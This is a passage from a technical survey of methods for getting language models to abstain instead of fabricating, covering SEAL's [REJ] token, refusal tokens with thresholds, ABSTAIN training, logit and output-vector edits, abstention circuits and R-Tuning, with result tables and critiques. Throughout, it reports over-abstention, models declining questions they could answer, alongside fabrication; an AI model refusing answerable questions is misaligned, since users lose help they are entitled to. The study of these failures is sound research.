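The evidence for interference is strong, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing. Kaplan and colleagues count only questions the model could answer before, so they measure forgetting. A habit of guessing would show up mostly on questions the model could never answer, which their test leaves out.

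They also offer two remedies, though neither gives the model a way to abstain. The first is to train only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The model then learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. The second penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy. With this penalty, the model learned the new facts and lost only about 2 points on the old ones.

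### Training with [REJ]

Removing unknown facts from the training data requires testing every model on every question. SEAL, a method by Huang and colleagues, instead uses probabilities the model already computes during training. It applies the [IDK] loss to questions with reference answers, with [REJ] in place of [IDK]. When the model's most likely token differs from the next token of the reference answer, the loss moves a share α of the target probability to [REJ], up to a limit τ, which Huang and colleagues set to 0.5. This trains the model less strongly on unfamiliar facts than ordinary fine-tuning does.

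The short training answers are full sentences that restate the question, such as "The lyrics to … were written by …". Most of the sentence is easy to predict, so the large values of α should fall on the name at the end. This makes α a better sign of a missing fact here than in ordinary prose, where a prediction is often wrong only because the text used different words.

This signal can disappear, however, as the model memorizes facts. Once the right token becomes its first choice, α is zero and the loss starts to lower the probability of [REJ]. Huang and colleagues trained for only three passes over the data, and the results of Gekhman and colleagues suggest that a model learns few unfamiliar facts that quickly. Much longer training would probably erase the model's tendency to predict [REJ] for those facts.

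To build the training data, the researchers had Llama-3.1-70B write questions and short answers from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. They kept 10,000 pairs, 6,000 with questions that Llama-3-8B could answer and 4,000 with questions it couldn't. They also used 2,000 opening sections as long answers, with page views as a proxy for what the model knew. Of these, 1,200 came from pages with more than 10,000 views a month and 800 from pages with fewer than 100. The known and unknown labels only set the mix of training examples, and the loss doesn't use them.

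### Choosing between answers

In the main experiments the model never abstains. The program forbids it to output [REJ] and uses the token's probability to choose between possible answers. It keeps the eight most promising partial answers as it writes (six for long answers), a procedure called beam search, and ranks them by

score = ln p(answer) − λ × average over tokens of ln(1 / (1 − p([REJ])))

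with λ = 1. Take two five-token answers with overall probabilities of 30% and 26%. In the likelier one, [REJ] has a probability of 60% at the crucial name and almost zero elsewhere, so the score is −1.20 − 0.18 = −1.38 or so. In the other, [REJ] reaches only 5%, the score is about −1.36, and this answer wins. Had the uncertain answer started at 40%, it would have won despite the penalty. Because the formula averages the penalty over the whole answer but does not average the log-probability, [REJ] decides only fairly close contests.

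The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA and SimpleQA.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on known facts only | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 35.2 | 37.2 | 38.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 33.6 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 32.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 40.1 | 37.1 | 37.5 | 38.9 |

The models answered practically every question, so nearly all the answers that weren't correct were fabrications. For Llama-3-8B, fabrications fell from about 65% of all questions with ordinary fine-tuning to 61% with SEAL. For the two Mistral models, they fell by about two percentage points. SEAL did better than removing the unknown facts, but only Llama-3-8B scored higher than it had before fine-tuning.

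On both long-answer tests, all three models also did better with SEAL than with ordinary fine-tuning, but worse than before any fine-tuning. On the biography test, Llama-3-8B's FActScore, roughly the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supports, was 33.1 before fine-tuning, 25.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 29.8 with SEAL.

Some of the gain may not come from [REJ]. The models with ordinary fine-tuning decoded greedily, always taking the most likely next token, while SEAL used beam search, which compares several candidates. When SEAL also decoded greedily, its short-answer averages were 37.1, 31.5 and 37.8, so the new loss accounts for roughly 40 to 55% of the improvement. The rest comes from beam search and the penalty together, and Huang and colleagues don't report beam search without the penalty.

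SEAL seems to do little harm to general ability. After fine-tuning on general instructions, SEAL models scored between 0.04 and 0.7 points higher than ordinary ones on AlpacaEval and IFEval, two tests of how well a model follows instructions. However, beam search increases the computation needed for each answer.

### Letting the model abstain

Huang and colleagues also tried a version that abstains. If [REJ] comes up while the model is writing, the program discards the unfinished answer and has the model write a refusal such as "I am not sure." In their plots, this version was better at both answering known questions and rejecting unknown ones than R-Tuning, which trains a model to admit ignorance in ordinary words.

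The probability of [REJ] carries information about missing knowledge. On 500 PopQA questions that the researchers rewrote as sentences to complete, this probability was below 10% for 75.2% of the known facts, and [REJ] was among the top three tokens for 77.8% of the unknown ones. The second figure overstates how often the model would abstain, because ranking third isn't enough to trigger a refusal. Raising τ made the model reject more questions, but τ is part of the training loss, so each new value requires fine-tuning again.

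### Refusal tokens with an adjustable threshold

*Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) makes the refusal rate adjustable after training. The method changes the training examples but not the loss. Every reply in the fine-tuning data begins with a new token, [refuse] if the reply declines the request and [respond] if it answers. The model learns to predict this token first, and the rest of the reply usually matches it. An operator can then set a threshold T. The program starts the reply with [refuse] whenever that token's probability exceeds T, so lowering T produces more refusals.

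A variant has a separate refusal token for each reason to decline. The reasons are categories from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline and similar ones that it should answer. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on about 10,000 of the requests to decline, 1,000 of the requests to answer and a large set of ordinary conversations. The table gives the percentage of test requests that the model declined, first with normal sampling and then with a threshold of 0.1.

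| Type of request | One token, normal | One token, T = 0.1 | Category tokens, normal | Category tokens, T = 0.1 for two types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the model's own opinions or feelings | 87.8 | 93.8 | 85.2 | 90.1 |
| Has no definite answer | 85.8 | 88.5 | 85.6 | 93.6 |
| Is incomplete or has a false premise | 90.7 | 95.0 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| Needs abilities or information the model lacks | 90.4 | 94.8 | 85.4 | 89.2 |
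| Is harmful | 99.5 | 100 | 99.2 | 98.7 |
| Should get an answer | 13.3 | 22.8 | 11.6 | 11.9 |

Lowering the threshold for a single refusal token raised refusals everywhere, including on requests the model should have answered. With category tokens, the researchers lowered the threshold only for requests for opinions and questions with no definite answer. Refusals of those two types rose by 5 and 8 points, and unwanted refusals hardly changed.

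At the other extreme, an operator can switch [refuse] off. On XSTest, a set of harmful prompts and harmless ones that resemble them, this cut refusals of harmless prompts from 16.4% to 5.6% and of harmful prompts from 90.5% to 63.5%. The model can still write a refusal after [respond], so the threshold doesn't give full control. In a CoCoNot run with normal sampling, 46 of the 323 replies that began with [respond] were refusals.

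The tokens also helped without any adjustment. A model trained on the same data without special tokens declined 18.2% of the answerable requests, compared with 13.3% for the model with one refusal token. The model without tokens also declined fewer requests of every type that it should have declined. Average scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning were about the same, 61.6% without the token and 62.0% with it.

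### Which refusals concern missing knowledge

CoCoNot has no category for ordinary facts that a particular model never learned. Some of its prompts are harmful requests, which call for safety refusals. Others ask about feelings, but a model's lack of feelings isn't a gap in its factual knowledge. Questions without a definite answer are closer to the problem of fabrication, but nobody can answer them, so the same labels apply to every model.

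The closest experiment concerns events after the model's training data ends. Jain and colleagues used Llama-3 70B to write about 2,000 questions from recent news articles, which they paired with refusals, and about 2,000 answerable questions from articles published between 1990 and 2020. Adding the refusals to the fine-tuning data raised the share of recent questions the model declined from 12% to 67%. In a related experiment, training on the refusals alone made the model decline about 15% of TriviaQA questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented this over-abstention.

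However, a model can tell the two groups apart by their wording. The prompt for the recent questions encouraged phrases such as "this year" and "last month", while the prompt for the older ones banned such phrases and asked for exact dates. One of the test questions asks for Australia's unemployment rate "last month". A model can learn to decline the recent questions because of these phrases, regardless of whether it could answer them.

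The replies to the older questions have a more serious flaw. To avoid copying the articles, the researchers had Llama-3 70B answer from memory and told it to "feel free to make up information" without admitting that it had. Some of the examples that teach the model when to answer may therefore be fabricated, which is the kind of training data Gekhman and colleagues warn about. The evaluation would not have revealed any harm, because the judge, another language model, was told to ignore accuracy, so the experiments measure how often the model declines to answer but not how often it fabricates.

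Jain and colleagues give the example of a model asked when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". With a low threshold, the response starts with [refuse] and identifies H. G. Wells as the author, but with a high threshold it starts with [respond] and gives the date as 1952.

### The ABSTAIN token and scrambled input

In *All We Also Need Is ABSTAIN*, Kanber (2025) scrambles the input of some training examples and makes a new ABSTAIN token the correct answer. This can produce any number of examples without human labels.

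The main test used a tiny network that maps one token to another, with 100 possible inputs. Kanber trained it on 20 pairs shown a hundred times each and 20 pairs shown once, and held back another 20 for testing. Without ABSTAIN, the network gave a confident wrong answer to 95% of the held-back inputs. With ABSTAIN, it abstained on all of them. It still got every common pair right, but its accuracy on the pairs shown once fell from 100% to 55%, and it abstained on the other 45%.

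The drop to 0% is weak evidence of how the network handles unfamiliar facts. Kanber scrambled an input by shifting its token number by a random amount. There were only 100 possible inputs, so many of the scrambled ones were probably tokens Kanber had held back, and the network may have learned directly to answer those with ABSTAIN.

The second test used a small version of BERT that answers questions about a supplied passage. These are averages over three training runs:

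| Share of training passages scrambled | Right answers | Abstained on normal questions | Abstained on nonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 55.0% | 3.2% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 55.2% | 8.5% | 94.5% |

Most of the model's errors were on normal, readable questions. If the accuracy figures cover all of these questions, the share it answered wrongly fell only from about 42% to 36%, even in the version that caught 94.5% of the nonsense inputs.

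Corrupted input is a weak stand-in for ignorance because scrambling leaves traces in the text that a model can detect without using its stored knowledge. "Where was this composer born?" is equally well formed whether the composer is Mozart or someone absent from the model's training data. Scrambled questions can also be answerable. A model could easily answer "France the of capital what is" with Paris. Training with ABSTAIN may still help with garbled documents or broken text, but those are a small part of the fabrication problem.

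### What the three tokens mean

| Token | When the training target includes it | Does this depend on the particular model? |
|---|---|---|
| [REJ] | The model's first choice differs from the next token of the reference answer | Yes |
| [refuse] | The reply in the training data is a refusal | No |
| ABSTAIN | The program has scrambled the input | No |

Suppose two models train on the same question about a minor composer's birthplace, and only one of them knows the answer. With [REJ], only the model that doesn't know gets a target that includes the token. With [refuse] or ABSTAIN, both models get the same target, and if the question is readable and has an ordinary answer, that target is to answer it. Lowering the threshold for [refuse] would make both models decline more often, but it can't teach either one which birthplaces it knows.

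This limitation comes from the labels, which a developer could change by first testing the model and then putting [refuse] before the replies to questions it got wrong. This would tie the token to that model's knowledge and keep the adjustable threshold. Jain and colleagues did not try this.

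## Shifting the output layer of a finished model toward abstention

A model must be trained to use the tokens [IDK], [REJ] and [refuse]. Another approach takes less compute. It keeps the vocabulary unchanged and raises the scores of words the finished model already uses to decline, such as "Unfortunately" or the "I" in "I don't know". The engineer makes this change in the output layer, which converts the final internal state into a score, or logit, for each token. How much it helps depends on how well the logits already separate the questions a model should answer from those it shouldn't.

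### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen and colleagues measure this separation with the commit-abstain margin, which they calculate before the model writes its first token:

margin = highest logit among answering tokens − highest logit among abstention tokens

If the margin is negative, the most likely first token is one that begins an abstention. The list of abstention tokens comes from ten models' replies to 1,000 unanswerable questions. Annotators checked the first tokens of the abstentions, which left 17 tokens. All other tokens in the vocabulary count as answering tokens.

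The ten models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters and come from five families: Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi. Each model got 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks (KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue), half of them unanswerable. In all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, the margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.640 to 0.913 and a mean of 0.81.

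With the cut-off at zero, the models also leaned toward abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions, slightly more than the 27% of unanswerable ones they leaned toward answering. The balance between these errors varied widely:

| Model and benchmark | Leans toward answering unanswerable questions | Leans toward abstaining on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, SQuAD 2.0 | 59.6% | 16.8% |
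| Llama 8B, KUQ | 34.6% | 28.6% |
| Llama 8B, MuSiQue | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Mean of all 30 | 27% | 29% |

Shifting the output layer toward abstention would help Gemma 4B on SQuAD, but Llama 8B on MuSiQue needs a shift toward answering. A question counts as "answerable" here if an answer exists, even if the model never learned it, so some of the 29% may be sensible abstentions.

### Adding a constant to the abstention logits

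The simplest edit is a logit bias, which adds a number b to the logit of every abstention token. Its effect on the first token follows from the definition of the margin, without any experiment. The highest abstention logit rises by b and the answering logits stay the same, so

new margin = margin − b

The model now abstains when its original margin is below b instead of below zero. Every question's margin falls by the same amount, so the order of the questions doesn't change and the AUROC stays the same. A larger b prevents more fabrications but causes more over-abstentions, and it can't make the model better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The adjustable threshold for [refuse] has the same limitation.

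A bias of b multiplies the odds of an abstention token against any answering token by e^b, which is 2.7 for b = 1, 7.4 for b = 2 and 55 for b = 4.

### Adding a vector to the output vectors

A second kind of edit adds the same vector w to the output vector of every abstention token. This too is a derivation, and no published experiment appears to have tested the edit for abstention. If u is a token's original output vector and r is the final internal state, the token's new logit is

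(u + w) · r = u · r + w · r

All 17 abstention logits rise by w · r, which gives

new margin = margin − w · r

The shift varies from question to question because r does. The edit works as a linear detector attached to the abstention tokens, and it can improve the ranking if w · r tends to be larger for questions the model should decline.

In an invented example, r has only two entries. The first is the margin itself, and the second is a signal of ignorance that the original output layer does not use.

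| Question | Should the model abstain? | r | Margin | Margin with b = 1.5 | Margin with w = (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | No | (3, 0) | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Capital of Burkina Faso | No | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Winner of an election in 2090 | Yes | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| End date of a contract that has none | Yes | (−1, 1) | −1 | −2.5 | −4 |

With b = 1.5, the model wrongly abstains on the Burkina Faso question and still invents a winner for 2090. No constant b fixes both errors, because fixing the first requires b ≤ 1 and fixing the second requires b > 2. With w = (0, 3), the model gets all four decisions right, and the AUROC rises from 0.75 to 1.

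An engineer could find w the way researchers find a steering vector, by subtracting one group's average state from the other's, or by training a linear classifier. Both methods need labels, and labels that mark questions nobody can answer may again fail to cover facts this model never learned.

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal state. If a program adds a fixed vector v to the final state, each token's logit changes by u · v, where u is the token's output vector, and this change is the same for every question. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that, for a model that labels pairs of sentences, steering along the difference between two labels' output vectors amounts to adding a constant logit bias. In its experiments, steering only at the final label had the full effect, while steering only during the preceding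 reasoning had none. Steering at an earlier layer can do more than add a constant bias, because the later layers respond to the changed state differently for different questions.

### Side effects

Abstention tokens also occur in ordinary writing. If a model drafting a letter gives "I" a 5% chance of being the next word, a bias of 2.5 raises that chance to 39%. Many vocabularies have one token for "I" at the start of a text and another for "I" after a space, so the damage depends on which one the engineer edits. Applying the bias only to the first token of a reply avoids most of the problem, but the bias can't then help the model abstain halfway through a long answer. An output-vector edit would do less harm if w · r stayed near zero in ordinary sentences, though fitting w on the ends of questions doesn't guarantee this.

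When a bias applies throughout a text, its useful range can be narrow. The method in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) raises the logits of words typical of a desired characteristic. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 65% at a bias of 1.0 to 85% at 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and 2.5 as the text lost fluency and coherence.

A response can also start with a token typical of abstentions, such as "I", without being an abstention. The two nearly always go together in unedited models, where a high score for "I" usually comes with a general tendency to decline. Editing the output layer to raise that score doesn't change the rest of the network, so the model may still answer, for example with "I believe it was March".

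Some models also use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. Adding w to the shared vector for "I" would change the model's input representation whenever a user writes "I". The engineer can instead calculate w · r separately and add it to the 17 logits, which has the same effect on the output without changing the stored vectors.

### Tests on other behaviours

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HeadEdit*, came closest to testing an output-vector edit. They recorded final states for pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts, took the difference within each pair, and extracted the few directions along which these differences varied most. As the model runs, the program shrinks or reverses the part of the final state that lies along those directions, just before the output layer. With a single direction v of length 1 and a strength α, each token's logit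 changes by

−α × (u · v) × (v · r)

The correction depends on the token through u and on the question through r. It is equivalent to temporarily editing every output vector, so nobody has to pick the tokens by hand.

Before the edit, Qwen3-4B called external tools in 97.8% of cases where it needed none. The edit cut this to 52.9% and raised the model's accuracy in deciding whether to use a tool from 57.0% to 66.1%. In another test, where users pressed false claims on the model, its share of correct answers rose from 37.8% to 47.1%. Gemma and Llama models also became more accurate on both tasks.

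The accuracy figures matter more than the drop in unwanted calls. A rival steering method cut Llama's unnecessary calls from 100% to 5.8%, but accuracy fell from 63.2% to 41.1% because the model also stopped making calls it needed. A large constant bias toward abstention would fail in the same way.

The main comparison in *HeadEdit* doesn't include a constant bias, so it can't show how much of the gain required a correction that varies with the question. *Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026) makes that comparison for a model that classifies clinical documents. Applying the same shift to every document did more harm than good at every strength, while a correction that varied with the document fixed more errors than it caused.

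### Logit bias and feature steering in *Dr. No*

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) tested a constant bias toward abstention. Their main model, LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, answers multiple-choice questions about images. In the UNK-VQA benchmark, one option is "Unanswerable", and the researchers added a constant to its logit. This is an easy setting for a bias because the reply is a single letter, so the bias can't damage ordinary text and the model can't start to abstain and then answer anyway.

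Hasanov and colleagues compared the bias with feature steering, which relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few directions, called features, out of many thousands. To find useful features, they built 20,000 unanswerable questions, for instance by pairing a question with the wrong image or removing the correct option. They then looked for features that were more active when the model correctly abstained than when it correctly answered.

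While the model processes a prompt, the program adds the three strongest abstention features to the model's internal state and subtracts the three strongest answering features. It scales the change by how active the abstention features already are, so questions that barely activate them get little steering. "Dense steering" in the table below uses directions taken from the raw internal states, without the autoencoder.

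The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two, 2ab/(a + b), which is low if either of them is low.

| Method on UNK-VQA | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Prompt that encourages abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
| Bias of 1 | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3 |
| Bias of 2 | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0 |
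| Bias of 4 | 16.5% | 77.1% | 27.2 |
| Dense steering | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 |
| Feature steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

Feature steering leads by 2.4 points in the paper's main table, which lists only a bias of 1. The lead shrinks to 0.7 points against a bias of 2, which appears in an appendix, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for feature steering is 38.0. According to the appendix, the best range for the bias is about 1 to 4 across the benchmarks, though on UNK-VQA a bias of 4 already eliminates more than half of the right answers.

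A second benchmark, MM-UPD, pairs each answerable question with an unanswerable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. The average score over its three parts was 38.4% for the unmodified model, 40.2% with a bias of 1, 41.4% with a bias of 4 and 44.4% with feature steering. A simple cut-off on the answer's probability scored highest, at 48.1%.

Some of the MM-UPD results can't be explained by a constant bias alone. A positive bias can turn answers into abstentions but never the reverse. Yet in the part where the question doesn't fit the image, the unmodified model abstained correctly on 78.1% of the unanswerable versions, and the model with a bias of 0.5 on only 56.3%. Something else must have differed between the two runs. Feature steering beats the bias overall only because of this part of the benchmark. On the other two parts, a bias of 1 averages 40.5% and feature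 steering 37.9%.

Hasanov and colleagues also applied feature steering to text questions with Qwen3.5-2B. On a mix of solvable and unsolvable mathematical problems, steering raised the harmonic mean from 71.1 to 77.6, while the best probability cut-off reached 76.1. On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine several documents, steering did slightly worse than the unmodified model. They report no results for a logit bias on text, so its side effects on free-form answers remain untested.

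### The components behind the margin

A detector in the output layer can use only the information that reaches the final internal state. That state is a sum of contributions from all the attention heads, which move information between positions, and all the MLP sublayers, which process it at each position. Nguyen and colleagues studied which of these components determine the margin.

They gave each candidate component a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. First they adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open every gate and, in a separate run, pressure to close every gate. Nearly half of the gates moved with this pressure. The components whose gates resisted it make up what they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components.

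Components that stayed on when pushed shut were labeled "commitment-promoting", and those that stayed off when pushed open were labeled "abstention-promoting". These names can mislead because the label depends on whether a component contributes more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, regardless of whether the contribution is positive or negative. For example, a component that lowers the margin by 3 on unanswerable questions and does nothing on answerable ones would be an ideal abstention signal, but the rule labels it commitment-promoting.

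This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the "commitment-promoting" components, the model switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of test questions, and from answering to abstaining on only 3.4%. The mean AUROC also fell by 0.17, so these components evidently carry much of the information about which questions to decline.

The claim that abstention comes too late has better support because it doesn't depend only on the labels. On unanswerable questions, the contributions add up in favour of answering through the first 80% of the layers, even when the model ends up abstaining. In those cases, the running total drops only in the remaining layers.

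Amplifying the "abstention-promoting" components had a limited effect. At three times their normal strength, answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but abstentions on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%, much as they would with a constant bias. At a thousand times normal strength, the rate of unsupported answers was back up to about 26%. Because the network rescales its internal state, an enormous contribution outweighs everything else and only its direction matters, and that direction evidently doesn't lead reliably to abstention.

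Nguyen and colleagues got better results when they used the circuit to predict whether a question was answerable than when they amplified the circuit. They trained a small neural network to make this prediction from the separate contributions of the circuit's 16 to 64 components. The system abstains if the predicted probability that the question is answerable is too low.

| Decision rule | Correct decisions | Abstains on answerable questions | Answers unanswerable questions |
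|---|---|---|---|
| Margin below zero | 69.2% | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Network trained on the circuit | 81.4% | 12.7% | about 25% |

Accuracy rose by 12.2 points and false abstentions fell by a factor of 2.5, but unsupported answers decreased by only about five points. The last figure follows from the other two because the test has equal numbers of both kinds of question. Most of the gain therefore comes from the model answering more questions. The study didn't measure whether those extra answers were right, and some may be fabrications about facts the model never learned.

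A network of the same size trained on random components from outside the circuit reached only 69.4%, so the choice of components matters. A linear classifier trained on the circuit reached 79.8%. An output-vector edit is also linear, but it might do worse because it works on the final state, where the components' separate contributions have already been added together.

The improvement was largest on KUQ, from 70.7% to 92.3%, and much smaller on SQuAD 2.0, from 66.5% to 74.5%. KUQ's unanswerable questions are often recognizable from their wording. One is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. Llama 3B answered that data sharing and patient engagement can, and the trained network would have withheld that answer. The question is labeled unanswerable because it describes an open research problem, though many readers would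 find the answer reasonable.

Without further training, the networks also raised average accuracy on SelfAware, another set of questions with no definite answer, from 67% to 76%. Much like an external gate, the networks override the language model's decision without changing the model itself.

### Known and unknown names

Questions about people or places a model doesn't know are closer to everyday fabrication than unanswerable questions are. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal of missing knowledge in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

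Sparse autoencoders revealed some features that were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The best features made this distinction for all four types of entity and appeared in the middle layers. An unknown-entity feature responded to "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and to the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

These features also influence what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction to the internal state of the Gemma 2 2B chat model, it declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, though refusals fell only slightly overall. Refusals dropped sharply when the researchers edited the weights so that no component could write in the unknown-entity direction. (CASAL,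 a method that writes a shift toward abstention into the weights, works the other way.)

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before any chat training, so chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to the words for declining. But the steering was strong, at about twice the length of the internal state, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a related mechanism in Claude. A "default refusal" circuit treats a question as unfamiliar unless "known entity" features suppress the circuit. Michael Jordan's name activates those features, so Claude answers. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes that this override sometimes happens incorrectly. For example, Andrej Karpathy's name can activate the features even when Claude lacks the fact in question, and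 Claude may then invent one.

Claude declines by default and familiarity overrides that default, while in the models that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the early layers build toward answering. The difference may come from the models' training or from the questions, since an unanswerable question can contain many familiar names. A model can recognize a composer's name without knowing the composer's birthplace, so an output vector w based on familiarity would help with obscure people but could encourage fabrication about famous ones.

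### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied confidence in the answer itself. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They first made GPT-4o choose one of the four and recorded the probability it gave its choice, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on other questions. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

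Confidence recorded in the first round predicted abstention in the second far better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose, and was equally likely to do either at about 77%. Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same general pattern.

The abstentions weren't very selective, though. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to choose an option. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of questions and got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was therefore only 69.1%. Yet its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, answering only the most confident 43% of questions would have given an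 accuracy of about 94%. The prompt may partly explain the poor selectivity, since it warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B to test whether confidence causes the model's decision about whether to abstain. They built the steering vector from 25 questions on which the model's best option was much more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the gap was small.

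| Steering in Gemma 3 27B | Abstained | Accuracy on answered questions | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest toward low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% | 14% |
| Strongest toward high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% | 43% |

Steering greatly changed how often the model abstained but only slightly changed its accuracy on the questions it answered, so it acted mostly by shifting the threshold for abstaining. An estimated 67% of the effect came from moving probability between abstaining and the answer options, and 26% came from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

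This result is weaker evidence about confidence than the paper's title suggests. The gap used to build the vector is the multiple-choice version of the commit-abstain margin, and a model that always picks its most probable option abstains exactly when that gap is negative. Changing the gap is therefore bound to change abstention, whether or not the gap reflects a judgement about the answer. The first experiment avoids this problem by measuring confidence before the model had the option to abstain, but it shows only a correlation.

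In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but their abstention rates did not match what it required. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. It should never have abstained at that threshold, because the most likely of four options always has a probability of at least 25%. With the same prompt, Gemma abstained too rarely, on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%. Rewording the prompt helped. With 13 of 20 paraphrases, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%.

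## R-Tuning and its successors, which train on admissions of ignorance

Developers can also fine-tune a finished model on examples that admit ignorance in ordinary words, without adding a new token or changing the output layer. The examples must match what that model knows, because training it to admit ignorance of a fact it knows teaches it to withhold a right answer. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) set out the procedure that most later work follows, which is to ask the model the training questions first and then write admissions for the ones it gets wrong.

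### Building the training examples

The model answers every training question once, and a program compares each answer with the reference answer. Questions the model gets right count as known and the rest as unknown. In the original version, every example keeps its reference answer, followed by the fixed question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and then "I am sure" for known questions or "I am unsure" for unknown ones. A variant replaces each answer to an unknown question with one of 16 expressions such as "It is not known". Later methods mostly use "I don't know".

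The table shows the training targets for two questions from the paper, assuming the model first answers "Jakarta" and "New York".

| | Known question | Unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Where is Lion Air headquartered? | Where was Blaine Willenborg born? |
| Model's first answer | Jakarta | New York |
| Reference answer | Jakarta | Miami |
| Target, original version | Jakarta. (Fixed question) I am sure. | Miami. (Fixed question) I am unsure. |
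| Target, replacement version | Jakarta. | It is not known. |
| Target, most later methods | Jakarta. | I don't know. |

The original version never withholds an answer. After the model has answered, the program adds the fixed question and the words "I am", then reads the probability of "sure". It combines this with the probability of the answer to get a confidence score, and someone still has to choose a cut-off. The training target for the unknown question contains "Miami", a fact the model didn't know. Gekhman and colleagues found this kind of training example harmful, though a single pass through the data probably limited the damage. The replacement version avoids this problem but can't teach the model the missing answers.

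### What R-Tuning gained and lost

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three early LLaMA-type models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They scored the original version by average precision, which is high if the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, LLaMA-13B scored 94.4 with R-Tuning and 94.0 with ordinary fine-tuning. The gap widened to 77.3 against 64.1 on kinds of ParaRel questions absent from training, but the 7-billion-parameter model did worse with R-Tuning on those questions, 74.6 against 78.1.

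The replacement version does abstain, so its costs are easier to see. These figures for LLaMA-13B on familiar kinds of ParaRel questions follow from the paper's accuracy and answer rates:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 58.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| Replacement version of R-Tuning | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |

R-Tuning gives 53 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than the untrained model, and only three fewer right ones. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it gives 28 fewer wrong answers but also 28 fewer right ones. Its labels recorded which questions the model answered correctly before training, and ordinary fine-tuning would have raised the share of correct answers by 25 points.

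The labels were also unreliable on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, because each lucky guess among the four options becomes a "known" example. OpenLLaMA-3B got 21% of the test questions right, no better than guessing, so its labels reflected little besides chance. After training with the replacement version, it answered 6% of the questions and got 22% of those right.

Zhang and colleagues call abstention a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. Their models declined 87 to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal, the Leogoteo. But these test sets contained no answerable questions, so they can't show whether the models also decline questions they could answer.

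### Opposite labels and moving knowledge

The main weakness of this approach turned out to be over-abstention, where models decline questions they could have answered correctly. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues in which this kind of training cut the share of correct answers on TriviaQA from 45.1% to 28.6%.

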